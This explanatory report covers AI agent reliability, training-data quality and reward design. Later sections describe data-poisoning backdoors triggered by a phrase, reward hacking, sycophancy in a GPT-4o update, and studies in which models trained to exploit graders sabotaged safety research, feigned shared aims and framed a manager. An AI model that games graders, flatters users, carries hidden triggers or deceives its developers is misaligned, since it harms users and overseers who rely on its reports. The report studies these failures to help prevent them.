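Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. In the tracker's table, the most accurate agent has a discrimination of 0.54, so its confidence barely helps identify its wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.81, worse than the 0.84 it would have got by claiming 80% confidence every time. The next two agents by accuracy, both at about 79%, would also have scored better by always stating the same confidence. The agent with the highest overall reliability is slightly less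 accurate, at 74.6%, but has the best discrimination in the table.

Most agents cope well with tool failures and changed formats, though the researchers tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Surprisingly, rephrased requests cause more trouble. In Gupta's smaller study, success similarly fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests contained paraphrases, distracting details and corrections partway through. The exact size of the drop doesn't mean much, because Gupta used only 20 tasks, two runs for each set-up, and older models.

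The newest models break far fewer rules than their predecessors. On tau-bench, the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund, which is also the one a customer would mind most. These counts depend on a language model's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share errors, so a judge may overlook violations it would have committed itself.

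The team's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The finding for each metric is fairly solid, but the comparison of how fast accuracy and reliability improved is less so, because the two are on different scales. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves the overall reliability score little room to rise.

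Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect and developers keep moving to harder tasks, so inconsistency remains a problem. The agents on the tracker support this for now. It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere, because the researchers tested only two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold (the software around the model), and neither includes tasks involving a birthday party or a bank account.

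### Different routes to the same result

Whether an agent should take the same route every time depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues say that variety is welcome in a brainstorming tool, and that an agent with several routes may cope better with obstacles. An auditor who has to reconstruct what happened would prefer a fixed procedure. The researchers' two route metrics include only successful runs, so the variety they record did not stop the agent from succeeding. Users can leave these metrics out, but doing so affects the ranking. If consistency were scored on outcomes alone, the agent in seventh place, with an outcome score of 0.55, would fall to about tenth.

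Other evidence suggests that only some variation is harmful. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt 19 office tasks ten times each. The tasks included finding a free slot in a calendar, and looking up the sender of a message and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools the agents used scored 0.87 on average, while the details they passed to those tools, such as search terms, dates and message texts, scored 0.69. Vague requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the second score to 0.52, a bigger effect than the choice of model.

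Yagubyan then marked all 1,140 runs and found that 77.1% were correct. Where the sequence of tools was steady from run to run, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the details had no clear relation to success, probably because much of it was trivial, such as whether the name "Alice" had a capital letter. He proposes the steadiness of the tool sequence as a warning signal that needs no answer key. This seems useful, but his marking scheme inflates the connection between steadiness and success, because a run that skipped a required tool counted as wrong and also made the sequences less alike. He also found that 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps. This may not hold for longer work, since even the hard tasks took only about three steps on average.

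In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which agents read patient records and request tests, referrals or drugs. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs, on two small models and at two temperatures. With the larger model at the higher temperature, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 it entered different clinical content, such as a different test, recorded value or dose.

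In 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same result. That result was nearly always a fail, which hid the fact that the agent failed in a different way each time. Princeton's outcome consistency also misses these differences, because five failed runs score 1 whether the agent ordered nothing or five different drugs. The benchmark itself was also part of the problem. It reported that an order had gone through as long as the text was well formed, but when Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the real record server, it rejected orders sent to one of the addresses the agents used. An agent that had received the rejection could have tried again.

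Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models much smaller than those behind commercial agents, and they caution that a leading model might show none of this. In their study, the agent's orders never varied on a task it passed every time. At a temperature close to zero, orders from the same model differed in 11 of 21 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues concede that fixing the temperature at zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

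### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons combine an agent's reliability with the length of the task. METR has people attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those chances of success.

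A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so the model's large gains in completing long tasks some of the time came with little improvement in completing short tasks dependably. METR has since re-estimated many of its horizons with a larger set of tasks, so the figures have changed somewhat.

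A horizon in minutes is also harder to interpret than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a slight change in success on these short tasks can move an 80% horizon in that range by many minutes.

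METR has run out of hard tasks for measuring long time horizons. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR publishes no horizon for 99% success, which is the more serious gap for people who want to delegate errands. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all. That is a fair criticism of how people read the graph, but less so of METR, which also publishes an 80% version. METR expects horizons at higher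 success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been alike, but nobody has checked this at 99%, and the Opus 4.5 result shows that a single model can depart from the pattern.

The tasks favour the agent because METR chose self-contained ones that a program can mark. In November, METR released an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design a new evaluation for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

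Data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 4 hours at 80% by early 2026. Naam instead compares the companies' figures with horizons he extrapolates for newer models from a general index of capability, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled contractors who are new to the project. By Naam's account, an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. Allowing for that would still leave the extrapolated horizons three to four times too long.

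## Training data: what goes wrong and how it is checked

If an agent keeps inviting the wrong person to dinner in tests, the cause may be the examples its model learned from. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from a vast body of text that nobody has read in full, mostly from the public web, and from a much smaller set of demonstrations. Faults in either are easier to find before training than after, because nobody can pick individual examples out of the finished network.

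### Quality for a stated use

The quality of data depends on its intended use. Office calendars may be excellent data for an agent that schedules meetings but poor data for one that runs a household. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) traces this idea to Wang and Strong, who defined data quality as "fitness for use" in 1996. ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024), an international standard on data for machine learning, builds on the same idea. In its final draft, a data quality requirement consists of a property of the data and a criterion for accepting it, both tied to a stated use.

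*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), written for developers of safety-related systems, names four properties that data requirements should cover. Relevance means the data match the conditions of use. Data on German road signs would not be relevant for a car on British roads, an example from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). Completeness means the data cover the range of situations the system will meet. Accuracy means the data are true, including the answers people attach to them. Balance concerns how examples are distributed. The AMLAS guidance mentions a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on records 93.6% of which came from men, though doctors would use it for women too.

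### Two Annas in one calendar

Suppose a developer has 100,000 demonstrations for a calendar agent, and only 200 of them involve two contacts with the same name. In 190 of those 200, the right one is the person the owner contacted last. A model that always picks the most recent contact will then match 99.99% of the demonstrations if it makes no other mistakes, and training on the ten exceptions will do little to correct it. If an owner has just written to a colleague named Anna and then asks the agent to invite Anna to a child's party, meaning a school friend, the agent will invite the colleague.

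The developer could prevent this by writing requirements that somebody can test:

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Calendars look like those of households, with first names and nicknames | Compare them with calendars from volunteers |
| Completeness | At least 50 examples of each of 36 combinations | Count the examples in each combination |
| Accuracy | At most 1% of same-name examples show the wrong response | Have two people check a random sample |
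| Balance | The right person is the latest contact in 40% to 60% of same-name examples | Count them |

The 36 combinations come from three kinds of overlap (the same first name, the same full name, or a nickname that matches another person's name), four actions (invite, move, cancel or share details) and three levels of information (the request, the calendar or nothing shows which Anna is meant). Fifty examples of each combination make 1,800, so the developer needs at least 1,600 more. These thresholds are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify them, which the AMLAS guidance also calls for.

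Accuracy is the hardest of the four to get right here. When nothing shows which Anna the owner means, the correct demonstration has the agent ask the owner. If the people writing the demonstrations pick one instead, the model learns to guess.

### What never gets collected

Some situations are missing from training data because they are rare, and others because the collection method excludes them. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them in the car industry. One, who works with crash data, said that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording equipment. A team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and still lack "the 10% most important crashes", which by this person's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents. Records of completed errands similarly leave out the requests that users gave up on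 and handled by phone.

A coverage table shows some of these gaps. The developer lists how situations vary, divides each kind of variation into levels, and counts the examples in every combination. For a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, the AMLAS guidance counts 16,856 combinations. One empty cell might be a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The guidance acknowledges that most practical systems cannot fill every cell, so it asks developers to identify the empty ones and explain why the gaps are acceptable. The table covers only the kinds of variation that the developer thought to list, so counting examples by weather and time of day would not have revealed the crash problem.

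Developers also need provenance records, which show where each item came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. The AMLAS guidance calls for a log of decisions made while collecting, processing and adding to the data. If one supplier's demonstrations turn out to be careless, the developer can use the log to find the rest of that supplier's work. One interviewee said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". Provenance records also help with legal duties on data, but they establish only an item's history, and text from a reputable source can still be wrong.

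### Wrong labels

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "invite Anna Berg" for a calendar request. The best-known count of wrong labels, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For each item, the researchers obtained a prediction from a model that had not been trained on that item, and they used these predictions to flag the most doubtful labels. Five people then reviewed each flagged item the researchers sent for checking. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

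On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. Reviewers confirmed only 51% of the flagged labels on average, so deleting everything the method flagged would have removed many correct examples. Correcting the labels in two of the sets did not change which models performed best, but larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than small ones. These tasks were simple, and most had one short answer. Errors may be more common in tests for agents, given that nearly half of tau-bench's airline tasks were faulty.

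QuickDraw also shows how to estimate an error rate without checking everything. The method flagged 6.8 million sketches. Reviewers checked a random 2,500 of them and confirmed 1,870 as errors, or 74.8%. At that rate, about 5.1 million of the flagged sketches are errors. The 95% margin for a sample of this size is 1.7 percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between 5.0 and 5.2 million. This estimate does not include errors that the method failed to flag.

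Random samples are much worse at catching rare faults. If reviewers check 300 examples and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But in the calendar data, 300 random examples would include fewer than one same-name case on average, so this audit could pass even if all of those cases were wrong. The reviewers would have to sample the same-name cases separately.

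Reviewers also need a good way to settle disagreements. The AMLAS guidance cites a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. A model trained on labels for which the specialists had resolved their differences made 30% fewer errors than one trained on their majority vote.

In practice, many teams cannot give their data this much human attention. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that a script cannot detect a misplaced lane marking in laser-scan data, and that there is "no way to check every one of them". The engineer's team therefore trains a first model, runs it over all the data and sends back for correction the examples whose labels differ most from the model's predictions. This finds many mistakes, but if the annotators consistently misplace one type of marking, the model will learn to misplace it too, and the comparison will not flag those labels.

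### Duplicates, leaked tests and old facts

After collecting the data, developers clean and combine it. Web collections contain many copies of the same page, and training on 1,000 copies gives that page roughly 1,000 times the weight of a page that appears once. The model may then repeat the page word for word or treat one author's opinion as common knowledge. Software can find exact copies quickly by comparing short fingerprints computed from each document. Finding near-copies, such as the same news story under two headlines, takes more work and usually involves counting the short word sequences that two documents share.

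Test questions leak into training data in much the same way, because people post tests and their answers online. The model's score then overstates what it can do, so people rely on it more than they should, even if the model behaves no worse. Developers search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, and remove the matches. This misses paraphrases and translations, so keeping some tests secret is safer. The AMLAS guidance calls for a set of test data that the developers never see. If they knew the agent had failed on a particular pair of Annas, they could add that pair to the training data and pass the test without fixing the general problem.

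Some training data were accurate when collected but are now out of date. A model that learned a restaurant's opening hours two years ago may still state them confidently today, and a demonstration of a booking form becomes less useful when the form changes. Dates in the provenance records let a developer find and replace old demonstrations. For facts that change often, it is better to train the agent to look them up, since no collection of text stays current for long.

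### Text written by models

More and more of the available text comes from other models. Developers also generate examples deliberately, for instance by renaming a contact in an ordinary calendar demonstration to create a second Anna. One practitioner called machine-written text "silver data" at best and worried about models training on their own output in an endless loop. Another pointed out that artificial examples tend to cluster around the few real ones they came from. A thousand variations on 200 demonstrations would make the calendar data look much larger, but might include no household very different from the original ones.

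Generated data can also be more accurate than real data. One participant trusted distances from computer-generated scenes more than distances measured outdoors, because the program that draws a scene has the exact values. Another used artificial scenarios for events too rare to record. Labeling generated items and setting separate standards for them is therefore a sensible check. A developer might accept them for training but require real cases in the final test.

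### Poisoned documents

Most faults in data are accidents, but anyone can try to poison the data by publishing web text meant to make a model learn harmful behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to ordinary training text. The poisoned documents were meant to have a harmless effect, making the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

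A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 produced the effect at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the text. Souly and colleagues found the same in smaller experiments on later training, where the effect was compliance with harmful requests.

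A random audit would almost certainly miss so few documents. If all documents were equally long, the largest collection would contain about 155 million, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250. Ordinary tests may also miss the problem, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study did not test whether effects from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that hidden behaviour can survive clean later training in small agent models of up to 4 billion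 parameters, though they measured the poison as a share of the data rather than as a number of documents.

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because attackers must commit to their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Attackers also have to get their text into the training data, so provenance records and filters are more useful against poisoning than reading documents at random, although no filter will catch everything.

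### From a wrong action back to its data

When an agent makes a mistake, its developer may want to know which training examples caused it. An influence estimate predicts how an output would change if the developer had left certain examples out. The exact method is to retrain the model without them and compare the outputs, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Approximate methods compare the adjustment that training on each example would make to the network with the adjustment that would make the output more likely. The examples that match best may not have caused the mistake. A developer can test them by training two small models, one with those examples and one without, though a small model may not learn the same things as a large one.

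The practitioners Gopinath and colleagues interviewed described this kind of work as slow and indirect. One called it a "pixel to torque" problem, because when a car steers wrongly, it is hard to tell whether the camera image, the training data or the model caused the error. The work is also hard because separate teams manage the sources, the labels, the checks and the model, and often nobody is responsible for the whole chain, so a fault can pass through several stages that each look correct.

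Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, found similar gaps in interviews with 14 practitioners in the European Union. Technical and legal teams were unsure who was responsible for what, data passed through fragmented systems, and checks tended to happen in reaction to audits. Both studies are small and recruited partly through professional contacts, so they can't show how common these problems are. But the first study's participants came largely from car makers and other organisations with mature data practices, and there is little reason to expect a start-up with a household agent to do better.

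An agent's data can also go wrong after training, because the agent keeps collecting notes about its users and earlier work. One data architect described a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory and reloaded the code. No audit of the training data would have found that fault. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in any depth, but they reported that no role in their organisations covered it.

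### What ISO/IEC 5259 asks

The ISO/IEC 5259 series provides a common framework for these checks. The final draft of part 2 lists 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, balance, relevance, traceability, similarity and currentness. An organisation picks the characteristics that matter for its use, sets criteria for them, measures the data and reports whether the data meet the criteria. ISO/IEC 5259-3 (2024) sets requirements for managing this work, and either the organisation or an outside body can assess the result. ISO/IEC 5259-5 (2025) covers oversight by an organisation's governing body, which could help with the lack of ownership that practitioners describe.

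The standards leave the choice of characteristics and thresholds largely to the organisation, and part 3 explicitly does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. This is understandable for rules meant to fit every industry, but it means the maker of a calendar agent could follow them carefully and still overlook the case of two people with the same name. A buyer would learn more from the maker's requirements and measured results than from a statement that it follows the standard.

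### Why clean data is not enough

Clean data is hard to define at the scale of the web. If quality means fitness for a stated use, text with thousands of uses has no single standard to meet. A fraudulent email is a bad example for an agent that writes to customers, but an agent that sorts mail needs to have seen many of them. Removing all such emails from the training data might make an agent's own writing safer but also make the agent easier to deceive.

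A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. Even if all 190 demonstrations in which the right Anna was the latest contact were correct, the model would still learn a bad rule from them. An accurate recording of human driving may show bad driving, so developers have to judge whether the record is accurate and whether the behaviour was worth copying.

The AMLAS guidance says that data alone cannot guarantee that a system meets its safety requirements, and calls only for data good enough to make a safe model possible. The model's safety also depends on the rest of its training, including the rewards it receives during reinforcement learning.

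## Rewards, graders and practice environments: what they teach by mistake

A model trained on perfect demonstrations can still pick up bad habits during reinforcement learning, because it then learns from scores on its own attempts. The grader that gives those scores checks only part of what the developer wants, and the model learns whatever earns a high score.

### How a score becomes a habit

An agent might practise booking restaurant tables on a mock website, where the grader is a short program that gives 1 point if an attempt ends on a confirmation page and 0 if it doesn't. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. For example, the model might make eight attempts to book a table for this Friday. Four reserve the right table, one reserves a table for the following Friday, and three get stuck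 on the form. Five attempts score 1, so the average is 0.625. The program then adjusts the network to make the choices in the three attempts that scored 0 less likely and the choices in the other five a little more likely. All five beat the average by 0.375, so the booking for the wrong Friday gets the same boost as the correct ones.

Each adjustment in training changes the model very little, but over a great many adjustments, behaviour that scores more often gradually replaces the rest. If the restaurant is usually full this Friday, an agent that insists on the right date might reach a confirmation page half the time, while an agent that takes any free date nearly always does. Taking any date then earns about twice the reward, and with enough practice the model will mostly do that, even without any intention to cheat.

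Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high reward without completing the intended task. The underlying fault is a misspecified reward, which doesn't match the developer's aim. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution. The failure appears later, when the agent's owner arrives at the restaurant a week early.

A practice environment can teach an agent bad habits even if the grader scores every booking correctly. If the mock restaurant never charges a no-show fee, the agent loses nothing by reserving three tables and using one. If every mock payment goes through, the agent never learns what to do when a real card is declined.

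The developer can improve the grader by having it check the date, the number of guests and the number of tables reserved, but somebody has to think of each check first. No simple program can check some goals, such as striking the right tone in a message to a friend. For these goals, developers use people's ratings, or a model that predicts those ratings, and the model being trained learns to produce what people rate highly.

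### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with this kind of reward in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, made it markedly sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval through responses that look better to the people rating them but aren't. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

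OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. According to the later account, the company uses several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the behaviour that training produces. Staff often test many small changes separately before combining them in one update.

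The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

Giving more weight to an extra signal can reverse a model's preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

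OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. In its earlier, simpler account, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results from leaving out one change at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

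The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so it partly measured what the new reward had encouraged.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk for a while and its written principles discouraged it. No test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave its good test results more weight than the unease of a few testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

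The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recovery was fairly quick because an earlier version still existed, as with Jason Lemkin's deleted database.

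In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the chatbot's personality. In May it added that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the other measures looked good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

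The new rule on blocking releases addresses the decision that went wrong, though it depends on managers being willing to delay a product that users like. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is a less convincing remedy because it still rewards what people like. A personal agent trained for its owner's approval could learn to send cheerful reports of errands it had not done properly.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

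When an owner asks an agent to invite Anna and nothing in the calendar shows which of two Annas they mean, the agent should ask. But if the grader gives 1 point for inviting the right Anna and 0 for everything else, training would discourage asking, because asking earns nothing and picking one at random earns half a point on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this reasoning to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Some of these errors start in the first stage of training, when the model learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only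 once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but under right-or-wrong marking that answer scores zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores more than zero on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, "I don't know" might still score less than an answer with invented facts.

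They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer would still earn 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that the expected score is positive only when p(1 − t) is larger than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the stated confidence. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6.

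| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the user and the application. It may be more practical for agents, because their actions fall into recognisable types. A developer could set a penalty of 1 for a mistaken invitation that the owner can easily withdraw, and 9 or more for a mistaken payment. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that the stakes are higher for agents in any case, since confident errors can grow through later tool calls and transactions.

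The argument is about tests as well as training. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but set incentives that favour guessing. Developers want good benchmark scores and train for them, so tests influence training indirectly. The link is direct when the same marking supplies the reward, as it does in much of reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the argument's main claims in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

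### A reward for honest confidence

Penalties require a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by having the model give an answer together with its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for being right and loses the square of its confidence error.

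If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. The average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100% confidence instead, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, and the average falls to 0.20.

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the true chance that the model's answer is right and q is the chance the model states. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

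The reward for correctness is essential because, if only the confidence error counted, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew were wrong and stating zero confidence in them. Replacing the square with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, brings the problem back because that penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would then earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

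Damani and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. They compared the original model, one trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward, and one trained with the new reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so lower is better.

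| | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the task used for training and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, the usual reward made the model's calibration worse than before training. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on the first task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward.

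An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The model was sometimes highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. The experiments used a small model that answered questions, whereas an agent's confidence in an errand depends on many steps and on websites that can change. The recent agents on Princeton's tracker are better calibrated than older ones, but we can't tell from that which rewards their developers used.

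### When exploiting a grader leads to other misconduct

Learning to fool a grader can lead a model to behave harmfully in other situations, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about weaknesses in some of the company's coding environments, either in the instructions or through training on invented documents. They then ran reinforcement learning in those environments and tested the models in unrelated situations. Models that had learned to exploit the graders also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Some pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training produces broadly harmful behaviour that nobody trained for.

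Preventing the exploits stopped the spread to wider misconduct, and more varied safety training also helped. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that left the exploits in place. With this method, the training instructions say that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns the exploits but doesn't develop the wider misconduct. One plausible explanation is that models associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training them to cheat strengthens both, while permission makes the cheating look harmless.

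Outsiders could not repeat this work exactly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one set-up, they told the models about the graders' weaknesses and asked them not to exploit these. All four models still learned to do so under most training settings, which suggests that an instruction has little effect when training rewards breaking it.

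The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant whose programme will expand if another human manager is caught breaking financial rules, and it can frame one. The four most misaligned models in that set-up framed a manager in 4% to 27% of runs. Averages across all six tests were only 4.0% to 6.4%. When the models had learned about the weaknesses from invented documents, two of them exploited the graders, and those two framed a manager in 15% to 65% of runs. The largest model showed hardly any increase in misconduct in the first set-up.

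*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in a different open model with 70 billion parameters. The model was trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution would fail and only an exploit would earn the reward. Within 24 training steps, the runs that learned to exploit the tests were doing so nearly every time, and their misconduct rose as they learned. These five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misconduct scale from 0 to 1. Runs that never learned the exploits showed no such rise, and neither did models trained in a repaired version of the environment.

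Inoculation prompting worked in this experiment, and the models trained with it scored close to models that had never learned to exploit anything. But Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it. The difference could come from the models, the environments or the tests, so a developer can't assume the method will work on a new model.

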